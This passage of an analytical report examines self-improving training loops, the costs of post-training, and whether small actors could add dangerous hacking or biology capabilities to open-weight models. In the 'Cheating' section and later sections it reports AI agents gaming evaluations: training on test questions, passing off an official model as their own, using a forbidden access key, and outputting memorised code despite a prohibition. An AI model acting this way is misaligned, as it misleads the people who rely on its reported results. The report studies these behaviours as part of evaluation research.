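Ornith-1.5, which Ornith (2026) announced in August, is broader in scope. The model proposes new tasks, writes a harness for each, and attempts them, and it is trained by reinforcement learning on all three activities. It comes in versions with 9, 35 and 397 billion weights. Its predecessor, published in June 2026, was the first model released by a company called DeepReinforce, according to *Ornith-1.0* by the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

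Ornith reports that its largest version scored 56 on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, up from 8 for Ornith-1.0. Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model from Anthropic, scored 59. The 35-billion-weight version rose from 0 to 22, while Qwen3.6-35B also scored 0. Other gains were smaller. On SWE-bench Verified, an older test of fixing bugs in real software, the largest version rose from 82.4 to 86 and the 35-billion-weight version from 75.6 to 79.

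These scores do not isolate the effect of the loop. Ornith-1.0 already had additional pre-training and post-training on top of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, open-weight models from two other companies. No published comparison leaves out only the self-written tasks. The developer also gives no figure for training compute. Just running the largest version takes about 800 gigabytes of memory, which the developer suggests spreading over eight data-center chips. For the 35-billion-weight version, it suggests two.

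### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. One way to tell is to compare its success in one attempt with its success in many. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises the single-attempt chance to 60%, the model is twelve times as likely to succeed on its first attempt, but its chance in 64 attempts hardly changes because it was already close to 100%. The model has become more reliable at something it could already do. Training can also reduce the range of problems a model can solve. If the model settles on one approach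 and its single-attempt chance on another problem falls from 2% to zero, its chance of solving that problem in 64 attempts falls from about 73% to zero.

According to *Frontis-MA1*'s summary of a 2025 analysis by Yue and colleagues, reinforcement learning with a verifier can make a model succeed more reliably on its first attempt by reinforcing solutions that already earn rewards. It adds little when the model gets many attempts. Distillation can introduce solutions that did not appear in the original model's samples.

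The voting experiments support the same conclusion. The original model's stored votes trained it about as well as votes updated during training, so most of the useful signal was in its answers from the start. Shafayat and colleagues also trained the model on the test questions, without the answers, and compared majority votes of 32 attempts before and after. The vote became only a little more accurate, whereas accuracy on single attempts had roughly doubled in the main experiments. The two results come from different set-ups, but together they suggest that self-training largely taught the model to give in a single attempt the answer it would otherwise have reached by voting.

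Hebbar and colleagues argue that training gives the model new abilities. In the gene-activity task, changes to the harness never led the model to round its results to whole, non-negative numbers, although molecule counts can't be anything else. The first version with trained weights did so in two lines of code. They also report that, through training, the model learned ways of programming the graphics chip that the base model never produced under any harness.

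This does not show that the base model was incapable of these things. Rounding is elementary, and gpt-oss-120b had surely seen it many times in pre-training. Reinforcement learning also produces many attempts, whereas the harness stage ran for only several rounds. A fair test, which the paper does not include, would give the untrained model as many attempts as the training used and check whether any contained the new step.

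The Frontis-MA1 result is harder to explain as better luck on the first attempt. In one set of runs, the search tested an average of about 46 programs per competition, and the trained model won 14 more medals than the original model did in the same 12 hours. But each program builds on earlier ones, so a model that makes fewer mistakes at each step gets further in the same time, even if it has learned nothing new. The training also began with examples from stronger models, and Yue and colleagues would expect new abilities to come from those examples.

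Ornith's rise from 0 to 22 on DeepSWE is ambiguous in the same way. The earlier model solved none of the tasks when tested, but it might have solved some in a thousand attempts.

This evidence suggests that training a model on its own votes mainly makes it more reliable. New ability is more plausible when a loop brings in outside information, either from a stronger teacher or from long experiments whose results the model could not have predicted. It is still unclear how much verifier-based training adds without a teacher.

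The distinction matters less to someone who wants a useful tool. If a job takes ten steps and fails when any step goes wrong, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 11% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 60%. Becoming more reliable at skills it already has could therefore let a model do work that it could rarely complete before.

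### Conditions for lasting gains

No single experiment has varied every factor that might matter, but the results agree that several do. The most important is a verifier that measures the real goal. Loops that checked answers by running programs, or that used true answers, kept a meaningful signal as the model changed. But even a good verifier can become less reliable as a system is optimized against it. Hebbar and colleagues warn that changing both the harness and the weights to suit one fixed check can produce a system that scores well on that check but breaks when either part changes.

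Developers also have to keep the answers hidden from the model. Frontis-MA1's tasks store them separately from the files the model can read. Ornith's SWE-bench tests removed the projects' version histories and blocked network access, because the model could otherwise have looked up the published fix.

The base model must already succeed some of the time, or have a stronger teacher to copy. Hebbar and colleagues describe a workaround for when successes are very rare. The system first trains the model to copy its own best attempts, then starts reinforcement learning once the model succeeds more often.

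The problems also have to get harder as the model improves. Easy problems kept the voting loop from collapsing, but a model eventually stops learning from them. Writing new tasks can delay that point. This works best where a program can check the answers, since a model that writes both the question and the answer can get both wrong.

When only a judge model can score the work, the judge should stay fixed as the model it grades changes. The stored votes show the value of a fixed standard, but even a fixed judge has biases that a model can exploit. A small set of answers checked by people or by some other independent means can reveal when this has begun. For DAPO, 174 problems were enough, so someone who can recognize good work in a field may need only a few days of checking to know when to stop training.

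## What does a loop cost, and which costs does AI feedback remove?

A self-improvement loop has four costs: labels, computing power, skilled engineering, and the tasks or training environments (simulated settings in which a model acts and software scores the result). AI feedback directly cuts only the cost of labels. AI agents now reduce two of the other costs by doing some of the engineering and building some of the environments. Computing power is cheap for small models but still a serious expense for the largest open-weight ones.

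### The price of 50,000 comparisons

Suppose a small company wants 50,000 comparisons, each recording which of two answers is better. DeepSeek used 66,000 for R1's helpfulness reward. For each of the company's comparisons, the judge model reads 1,500 tokens (the request, both answers and the criteria) and writes a 200-token verdict.

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.AI released in August 2026, could do the judging. ApXML's *GLM-5.3*, a catalog page, lists it at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. The hosting company behind Featherless' *zai-org/GLM-5.3* (2026) charges the same. The bill is then:

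Input: 50,000 × 1,500 = 75 million tokens, at $1.40 per million = $105

Output: 50,000 × 200 = 10 million tokens, at $4.40 per million = $44

Total: $149, or about 0.3 cents per comparison

The total depends on how many times the judge compares each pair and how much it reasons before each verdict. Judging every pair twice, once with the answers in each order, costs $298. If the judge reasons for 2,000 tokens before each verdict, a single pass costs $589, and four passes, the number DeepSeek used, cost about $2,360. The original job costs only about $16 if the judge is the smaller model in the family, at the $0.15 and $0.50 that ApXML's *GLM-5.3 Flash* gives for it.

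*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early comparison of AI and human feedback, estimated that one human judgment on a pair of short summaries costs $0.67, based on 304 words of reading at 11 cents per 50 words. At that price, 50,000 comparisons cost $33,500. But the pairs in the example are longer. If 1,500 tokens is about 1,100 words, the same rate gives roughly $2.40 a pair, or $120,000 in total. The estimate leaves out the cost of training labelers and the higher pay of experts, so labels in a specialized field would cost more.

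The same paper put the cost of an AI label at $0.06, with each pair judged in both orders. AI labels were therefore already about eleven times cheaper than human ones in 2023, when 50,000 AI labels would have cost $3,000. Judging a pair in both orders with GLM-5.3 costs about a tenth of the 2023 price. Since $3,000 was already a small sum for a company, the latest fall in price matters mainly to individuals.

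The saving matters most to people with the smallest budgets. Human labels costing $33,500 are far beyond someone with $1,000 to spend, but would take a third of a $100,000 budget and about 3% of a $1 million budget. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes a similar point, that the price difference opened this kind of training to people who could not afford to experiment with it before.

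Cheap labels save money only if they work. A 2026 statistical review, also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarizing and dialogue. The textbook describes human labels as noisy but not very biased, whereas a judge model's errors tend to be in the same direction. It recommends AI feedback for beginners but says larger operations will probably add human feedback eventually. It also describes a compromise in which people label only the difficult cases. Having people label 2% of the 50,000 pairs at $0.67 each would add $670, more than the judge costs.

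A loop that uses a verifier has no labeling cost. Labeling costs more when a judge scores every attempt, because reinforcement learning produces so many. R1-Zero's training involved about 5.3 million attempts. At the prices above, a judge could score that many for about $16,000, while human labelers would charge about $3.6 million. OpenAI avoided paying people to score every attempt by using a reward model for InstructGPT, so AI feedback replaces a human expense that developers could already limit.

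### Ten hours on one chip

Turning the labels into a trained model also takes computing power and an engineer's time. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether AI agents could do the engineer's work on a small budget.

Each agent received a base model, one test to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on a single H100. It received no training data or starter code, so it had to find or create the data, write the training program, fix its own errors and submit a finished model. It could not train on the test questions or submit a different model. Pairing four base models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, with seven tests gave 28 tasks. The tests covered school and competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming, creative writing, health advice and function calling, which means writing the exact command that makes software do something.

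Rank and colleagues estimate that renting an H100 costs $2.50 to $3 an hour, so computing cost up to about $30 per task and up to about $840 for the full set. The agents' own fees for a full run varied more, from under $35 with some OpenAI models to about $170 with the open-weight GLM-5 and between $600 and $750 with Claude Opus 4.6.

In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short programs. Its first training run, on about 203,000 examples, would have taken some 15 hours and ran out of time. Claude then cut the data to 20,000 examples and completed a run. When the trained model failed to load, Claude identified the missing file and downloaded it. A final round of training on 30,000 examples raised the score from 0% to 37.3%. The session lasted nine hours and twenty minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees, plus the chip.

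The overall score is a weighted average across the seven tests, in which each test's weight is proportional to

w = 1 / (official model's score − base model's score).

The "official model" is the version that the base model's developer post-trained and released. On competition mathematics, official models scored 29.2% and base models 1.7%, a gap of 27.5 points. On function calling the gap was 83.5 points, so one point in competition mathematics counts about three times as much as one in function calling.

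The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained base models and 51.1% for the official versions. The gain over the base models overstates what the models learned, because base models can often produce the right answer but fail to give it in the required format. With a few worked examples in the prompt and no training, the base models scored 18.1%. Rank and colleagues expected that agents could reach around 30% largely by teaching format and instruction-following, and that going much further would require harder methods such as distillation or reinforcement learning.

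The agents did better on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official version. An agent also brought SmolLM3-3B, another small model, to 91%, compared with 84% for its official version. The official versions took thousands of chip-hours, but their developers wanted general assistants, while each agent had to improve only one score. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, treats the overall score as a measure of broad post-training ability, which describes the agents and not the specialist models they produced.

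### Cheating

Some of the agents broke the rules. A judge model read each run's code and data, and any run it flagged received the base model's score. In one round of evaluations, it flagged 23 cases of training on test material, from five agents. Opus 4.6, the best-scoring agent, was also flagged most often, 12 times in 84 runs. In one flagged run, it copied test problems and changed only the function names. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science test and repeated them ten times in its training data. Kimi K2.5, after several failed attempts at training, submitted the official version of the model as its own work.

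GPT-5.1 Codex Max used an access key to generate training data after noting earlier in the session that this was forbidden. It also repeatedly trained on function-calling test questions, which the test's publisher had labeled "train". This casts some doubt on its 89% score, the study's best-known result. The judge should have caught a contaminated run and replaced its score, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that it can make mistakes.

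An agent paid to improve a model may cheat by returning one with an excellent score but no new ability. The buyer has to pay for an independent test to detect this, which is one of the costs that AI feedback does not remove.

### Scores in late 2026

Agents improved quickly after March. On the original seven tests, GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 36.23% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 32.90%, according to public results collected in *TrainExplorer* (2026). The open-weight Kimi K3 scored 31.96%, up from 10.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, in March.

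Version 1.2 of the benchmark drops function calling, where agents had made their largest gains, and changes the weights, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) took the following results for the base model Qwen3-4B from the official leaderboard in early November, except for GLM-5.3, which they ran themselves.

| Agent that trained Qwen3-4B | Agent's weights | Score on version 1.2 |
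|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 15.49 |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 36.56 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 39.01 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 39.37 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 50.81 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | closed | 53.68 |
| None (official version) | – | 61.23 |

Fable 5.1 beat the official version on three of the six tests (writing, health advice and programming), but scored 25.33% on competition mathematics, compared with the official version's 53.33%. The best open-weight agents achieved about half of the official version's improvement over the base model, and the best closed agent achieved more than four-fifths.

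Better software narrows that gap. *TrainExplorer* used GLM-5.2 in a system that consults a library of more than 300 research papers, then changes one part of the training process at a time so it can tell which change helped. The system scored 39.02% on the seven original tests, compared with 31.70% for the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Ordinary agents tend to stay with their first idea. Claude Code changed its training objective or data source from one run to the next 9.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for *TrainExplorer*.

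Developers can also train an agent to be a better engineer. Zheng and colleagues collected 350 complete records of agents training models. GLM-5.3 judged each decision in the records three times, and the researchers then fine-tuned GLM-5.3 on the records, leaving out messages linked to poor decisions. Its score rose from 36.56 to 48.24, close to the leading closed agents. Training on the full records gave 45.61, so most of the gain came from the records and the AI feedback added the rest. The training material included content related to the programming test, but that test counts for only about 11% of the total.

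The labels in this project cost little, but the records behind them were expensive to produce. If each of the 350 runs used ten hours on an H100, the H100 time alone would have cost between about $9,000 and $10,500, not counting runs discarded for breaking the rules or improving the model too little.

Small models can learn to do the same work. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B on 1,240 examples from sessions in which stronger models did post-training. Its score on the seven original tests rose from 13.08 to 29.95, compared with 29.52 for GLM-5.2 and 36.36 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, in the same set-up. The researchers downloaded useful datasets in advance for every agent, which made the job easier than the official version. Even so, a model that runs on one or two data-center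 chips now does this kind of engineering about as well as a much larger one.

### Tasks and training environments

To produce those examples, Gao and colleagues first needed tasks for an agent to practice on. Software problems come with tests that programmers wrote, and Kaggle competitions come with data and scoring rules. Post-training had no similar collection of ready-made tasks, so they built a system to create them from published research.

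The system searched three years of papers from seven leading conferences, along with an existing platform of AI tests, for datasets on which training might improve a model. An agent screened the candidates and kept 547. For each, an agent then had to find the data, work out how success was originally measured, install the necessary software and check that the scoring ran. This left 315 working environments. The researchers removed those with unstable scores or special hardware needs. They also removed any on which GPT-5-mini failed to beat a small base model by at least ten percentage points, because a test that cannot separate a strong model from a weak one gives little guidance. These removals left 281 environments.

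Automation therefore cut the cost of building environments, but the system depended on work that other people had already published. It would have had nothing to convert in a field with no public datasets. The largest group of environments, about 32%, tested general question answering.

Large developers also spend heavily on this part. GLM-5.3 has the same pre-trained base as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement came from post-training, according to the hosting company immers.cloud in *GLM-5.3*. Z.AI used more computing power and a much larger, more varied set of environments for long tasks. Labels were not the main obstacle, or AI feedback would have let anyone with GLM-5.2 do the same.

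### Anthropic's automated researchers

The clearest figures for the cost of skill come from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In the study, AI agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and invented facts. Teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip and posted the score for the others to see. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

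An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while Anthropic paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. For a team of five agents, that is about $128 in model fees, while eight hours of one researcher's time costs $1,200. The comparison is biased toward the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. It still suggests that a small actor can buy a good deal of routine research skill cheaply. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own.

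People still had to decide what to measure. When Chen and colleagues let a team optimize a single test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that test. On one related test it closed only 2.0%, and on another it widened the gap by 11.9%. Good results elsewhere depended on scoring three to five tests at once and confirming that general ability had not declined. A second model also had to check for cheating, which it found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of those were agents resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

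The study also included a much larger model, an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on it in about 60 hours, and the best set contained about 2,400 examples. Training on that set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. By contrast, Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons to train Llama 2-Chat in 2023.

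The 2,400 examples came from simple templates and public datasets and would have cost almost nothing, but finding them took the resources of a laboratory. Anthropic already had the model, which had received some initial training on good behavior, and the machines to retrain and audit a leading model dozens of times in under three days. The audit covered only the ten problems the agent was trying to fix, so the result does not show that 2,400 examples can replace a full program of safety training.

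Two related experiments on open-weight models show what such a search costs. Chen and colleagues ran 12 agents for seven days on GLM-4-32B, and another 12 for seven days on Qwen2.5-72B. Each agent had eight H100s of its own. One search therefore used

12 agents × 8 chips × 168 hours = 16,128 chip-hours.

At $2.50 to $3 an hour, that comes to about $40,000 to $48,000. The agents' fees, at $4 an hour each, add about $8,000, and the chips that scored the results would cost extra. The agents closed 21.6% of the safety gap for the 32-billion-weight model and 38.7% for the larger one. They found their best method for the larger model after about 88 hours, so stopping then would have saved nearly half the money, but nobody could have known in advance when to stop.

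### Why small-model prices do not carry over

The $30 price of a PostTrainBench task depends on the model fitting on one chip. A common way of training all of a model's weights needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight: two for the weight, two for the direction in which to change it, and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages that keep the updates stable. A model with 4 billion weights therefore needs about 64 gigabytes, which fits on an H100 with 80 gigabytes.

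GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion weights, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Storing them in the usual 16-bit format takes about 1,500 gigabytes, and ApXML lists 16 H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, as the minimum to run the model. Training every weight by the same method would take about 12,000 gigabytes. That requires at least 86 H200s, or eleven servers with eight chips each, not counting memory for intermediate calculations. Reinforcement learning also needs a running copy of the model to produce attempts.

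Computation grows less than memory does. GLM-5.3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 40 billion of its weights for each token. Processing the same amount of text therefore takes about ten times as much computation as it does with a 4-billion-weight model. In principle, work that costs $30 on the small model would cost about $300 on GLM-5.3. But all eleven servers have to be rented at the same time, because the whole model has to fit in memory. Spreading a model over that many machines also wastes some of their capacity and takes specialized engineering.

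Even at the lower price of an H100, 88 chips cost $220 to $264 an hour, or about $37,000 to $44,000 a week. A $100,000 budget could therefore cover one short training run, but it may not cover a search. Each agent in Anthropic's experiments had its own eight chips. If each of 12 agents needed its own 88 for a week, the chips would cost about $440,000 to $530,000.

A developer can spend less by freezing the model and training a small set of added weights, which brings the memory needed much closer to that of the 16 chips required to run the model. This limits how much the training can change, but it is often enough for a narrow purpose. The developer can also use a smaller model from the same family, such as GLM-5.3 Flash. It has 320 billion weights and uses 18 billion per token, according to NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash*, and ApXML lists eight H200s as the minimum to run it.

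It is also less certain that an agent can cheaply replace an engineer at this scale, because almost all the evidence so far comes from models that fit on one server. *TrainExplorer* tested its agents only on models with up to 4 billion weights, and it lists larger models and training across many machines as open questions. PostTrainBench has the same limit. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-5.3, which shows that a team outside a large developer can do it, but people managed that training.

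### What each budget buys

The table applies these prices to the three budgets. Each row assumes the whole budget goes on one item, so a real project would get less of each. An AI comparison costs 0.3 cents, a human comparison costs $0.67, and an hour on an H100 costs between $2.50 and $3. The table covers only strengthening a model, since removing its safeguards can take far less data and computing.

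| | $1,000 | $100,000 | About $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI comparisons | about 336,000 | about 34 million | about 336 million |
| Human comparisons | about 1,500 | about 149,000 | about 1.5 million |
| H100 hours | 333–400 | 33,000–40,000 | 333,000–400,000 |
| Skill: agent at $4 an hour, or researcher at $150 | 250 agent hours, or about 7 researcher hours | 25,000 agent hours, or about 670 researcher hours | 250,000 agent hours, or about 6,700 researcher hours |
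| Small models | 33 to 40 ten-hour training runs on models of up to 4 billion weights | thousands of such runs | tens of thousands of such runs |
| Models of 32 to 72 billion weights | a few short runs | about two week-long searches by 12 agents | about 20 such searches |
| GLM-5.3, training every weight | about four hours on 88 chips, too short for a useful project | just over two weeks on 88 chips, with little room for failed attempts | about two week-long searches by 12 agents |
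| Tasks and environments | public problem sets and existing tests | automatic conversion of published datasets, with some checking by people | new environments for a few chosen skills |

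## Can a small actor add dangerous capabilities this way?

A budget of $100,000 or $1 million pays for a good deal of training, but the training may not produce a more dangerous model. Two well-documented cases had very different results. In August 2025 OpenAI imitated a well-funded outsider by deliberately training its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for harm, and gained little, especially in hacking. A year later Z.AI, a large developer working on its own product, improved an open-weight model through post-training alone, and the model's score on a test of attacking software more than doubled.

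### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI tested how dangerous other people could make gpt-oss-120b once they had the weights, using a worst-case method it calls malicious fine-tuning. Its researchers took a nearly finished version of the model and continued its reinforcement learning on the company's own training system. They assumed a skilled attacker with at least $1 million to spend on computing, which is at or above the top of the small-actor range. Few such attackers would have training software as good as OpenAI's.

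For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to answer questions while using a web browser and to stop refusing requests. They used public question sets, OpenAI's internal collections, and examples that o3, another OpenAI model, helped to produce for the skill in which gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts. They then compared the trained model with a version of o3 that also did not refuse, using four internal evaluations that covered practical knowledge experts seldom write down, open questions about biological threats, and two kinds of laboratory troubleshooting.

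The trained model beat o3 by one point on practical knowledge and scored lower on the other three evaluations. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

Some of the improvement came only from the model no longer refusing to answer. The released model scored zero on the questions about threats because it refused them, while the trained model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The trained model remained below the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though some of the training had targeted that weakness.

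SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, ran four more evaluations with OpenAI. The trained model did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points better than a version of DeepSeek's R1 that could also use a browser. On OpenAI's own tests, it was generally the most capable open-weight model, but the margins were small. OpenAI had not given the other open-weight models the same training, so their worst-case scores would probably have been higher than reported. OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available.

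The cybersecurity results were weaker. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking exercises, some from school and college competitions, and tested it on professional-level exercises they had held back. Its score rose slightly, but within the margin of error. o3 did at least as well as every version of gpt-oss on every test. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, four of which it rated easy. No model, including o3, succeeded in any of them without hints.

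The researchers tried several other ways to improve the model's performance, including training it on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3 and having it choose among several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points. The researchers also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to reach a 75% success rate. A well-resourced group might be able to run that many attempts on its own machines, but doing so on someone else's live system would probably attract attention.

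### Why the hacking scores barely moved

OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in biology to the end of refusals and better use of the browser. Neither could help much with hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity exercises. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%.

Most of the failures came from general weaknesses in working as an agent and had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long its commands would take, made mistakes with its tools, ignored hints, or abandoned a promising approach too soon. These weaknesses would also spoil a long programming task. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in such general skills, so its researchers were not surprised that some extra practice on hacking exercises changed little.

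A shortage of training tasks might also explain the result. Frontis-MA1, which improved considerably at machine-learning engineering, used about 22 times as many as OpenAI did. OpenAI acknowledges that its training data was fairly small and did not fully cover the necessary skills. Its test therefore cannot show whether the model or the training data limited the result.

Newer models have also overtaken gpt-oss. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The same attack would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI used different networks, so the results are not directly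 comparable, but Kimi K3 succeeded without any further training by the testers.

Models have also improved at biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists laboratory troubleshooting among the tasks on which they now outperform experts with PhDs. That finding is about AI models in general and does not establish that any open-weight model has reached the same level. Still, OpenAI's result for one model in the summer of 2025 is a poor guide to what the same training would do to a stronger one.

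### GLM-5.3

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and on 14 August announced GLM-5.3, which is built on the same base. The table gives some of the scores from Z.AI's model card, the document that accompanies the weights. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in software to do something the software's owner did not intend.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (June) | Kimi K3 (July) | GLM-5.3 (August) | Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
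|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding software flaws | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 78.1% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: building exploits | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 40.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 70 | 130 | 120 | 293 |
| DeepSWE: ordinary software engineering | 46.2% | 67.5% | 66.9% | 58.0% | 72.7% |

The gain was much larger in building exploits than in finding flaws, where GLM-5.2 was already close to the best closed models. GLM-5.3 was still far behind GPT-5.6 Sol on both exploit tests.

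ExploitBench gives partial credit, so a model can score 54.4% without fully exploiting more than half of the flaws. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that an automatic check records which of 16 levels of success each exploit reaches, and the score is the share of all possible levels reached. In joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32% without reaching the most serious level, full control over what the target runs, on any of the 41 flaws. The leading closed models reached that level on an average of 20 flaws.

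Z.AI ran the tests behind the scores in the table, but outside testers have checked parts of the result. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on its own version of ExploitBench, a little below Z.AI's figure, so the model's low starting score looks accurate. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

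Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model it had given only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports 50 successes in 410 attempts by GLM-5.3, about 12%, compared with 56 successes for Mythos Preview. A difference of six could easily be chance. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has an interest in how governments treat open-weight models, but here it conceded that a rival's model had nearly matched one of its own.

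Results were more modest in a test of longer attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios in simulated networks, each requiring several dependent stages. The model completed only three of them at least once, though this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

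Part of the improvement was deliberate. Z.AI had the model practice finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. But the company writes in its model card that cyber capability developed faster than expected as it scaled up post-training. The broader set of training environments mentioned earlier was not limited to security. In a blog post quoted by Constellation Research, Z.AI describes the tasks as closer to "real units of expert work" than to coding exercises.

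The model's scores on ordinary long tasks rose at the same time. It gained about 21 points on DeepSWE and went from 19.4% to 42.5% on SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming jobs. This fits OpenAI's explanation of its own failure. If poor planning and clumsy tool use held gpt-oss back, a developer that improved those skills broadly should also see better hacking, as Z.AI did. However, Z.AI improved general skills and added security practice at once, and it has not published a comparison that separates their effects.

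### What a laboratory brought to the job

GLM-5.3 shows how much post-training can add to a fixed base, but not that a small actor could have added it. CAISI puts the 2025 revenue of its developer, Z.AI, at $105 million and the company's market value in July 2026 at about $65 billion. The largest small-actor budget, $1 million, is about 1% of that revenue. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an earlier model in the series, has more than 150 authors and describes pre-training that began with 27 trillion tokens of text.

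The cost of the post-training itself is unknown. Z.AI's model card gives no figures for computing, staff or the number of environments. *Z.ai's GLM-5.3* (news.baeke.info, 2026), a short news summary, mentions a month of scaling on systems that Z.AI had built for GLM-5.2. This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the two months between the two announcements.

A rough lower bound is possible. Training every weight of a model this size takes at least 88 data-center chips, which cost $220 to $264 an hour at the prices used earlier. A month of that comes to

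88 chips × 720 hours × $2.50 to $3 = about $158,000 to $190,000.

This is too much for a $100,000 budget but well within $1 million. The real cost was probably far higher, because the estimate leaves out failed runs, the machines that produce the attempts and run the tasks, the engineers, and the training environments.

Human labels matter little to whether a small actor can add dangerous capabilities. Z.AI credits its gains to reinforcement learning and synthetic environments, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

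### Automatic checks in software and in biology

A verifier suits hacking, as it suits programming, because the system can test an exploit by running it against an isolated copy of the software. The test takes seconds, gives the same result each time, and can run on thousands of machines at once.

Laboratory biology mostly has no such check. Someone has to carry out the procedure physically, which may take days or weeks, and a failure may be due to the instructions, materials or technique. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million scored attempts. With 1,000 computers, that many ten-second software checks would take about 15 hours. A laboratory running 100 one-day experiments at a time would need about 145 years to complete the same number.

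Developers therefore train and test models' biological skill mostly with written questions, which a program or a judge model can grade cheaply. But someone who knows the field still has to write the questions and decide what a good answer contains.

One of OpenAI's evaluations illustrates the work involved. Scientists with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online, then wrote three troubleshooting questions for each. They submitted more than 100 procedures, of which 52 passed quality checks, yielding 156 questions. Another 12 experts answered a third of the questions to provide a human baseline. OpenAI also notes that assembling some of its training data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

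Good answers to such questions are only indirect evidence of practical ability. A model might correctly explain why an experiment failed and still be of little use to someone who lacks the manual skill to repeat it. OpenAI describes most of its evaluations as harmless stand-ins for the steps that matter. A small actor that trained a model on written questions would also be unsure whether the model could help in practice, and would have fewer ways to find out than OpenAI does.

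Software checks can miss problems too. Pogorelec reports that in one set of tests, Irregular explicitly forbade GLM-5.3 to output code reproduced from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. A verifier that checked only the answer would have rewarded this. In a separate test, where remembering code was allowed, it contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Scores for finding flaws in public code may therefore overstate how well a model would do with code it had never seen.

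The simulated networks are also easier than real ones. The network that Kimi K3 completed has no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. Training on such a network could make a model better at attacking poorly defended systems without making it better at avoiding detection.

### Training compared with waiting

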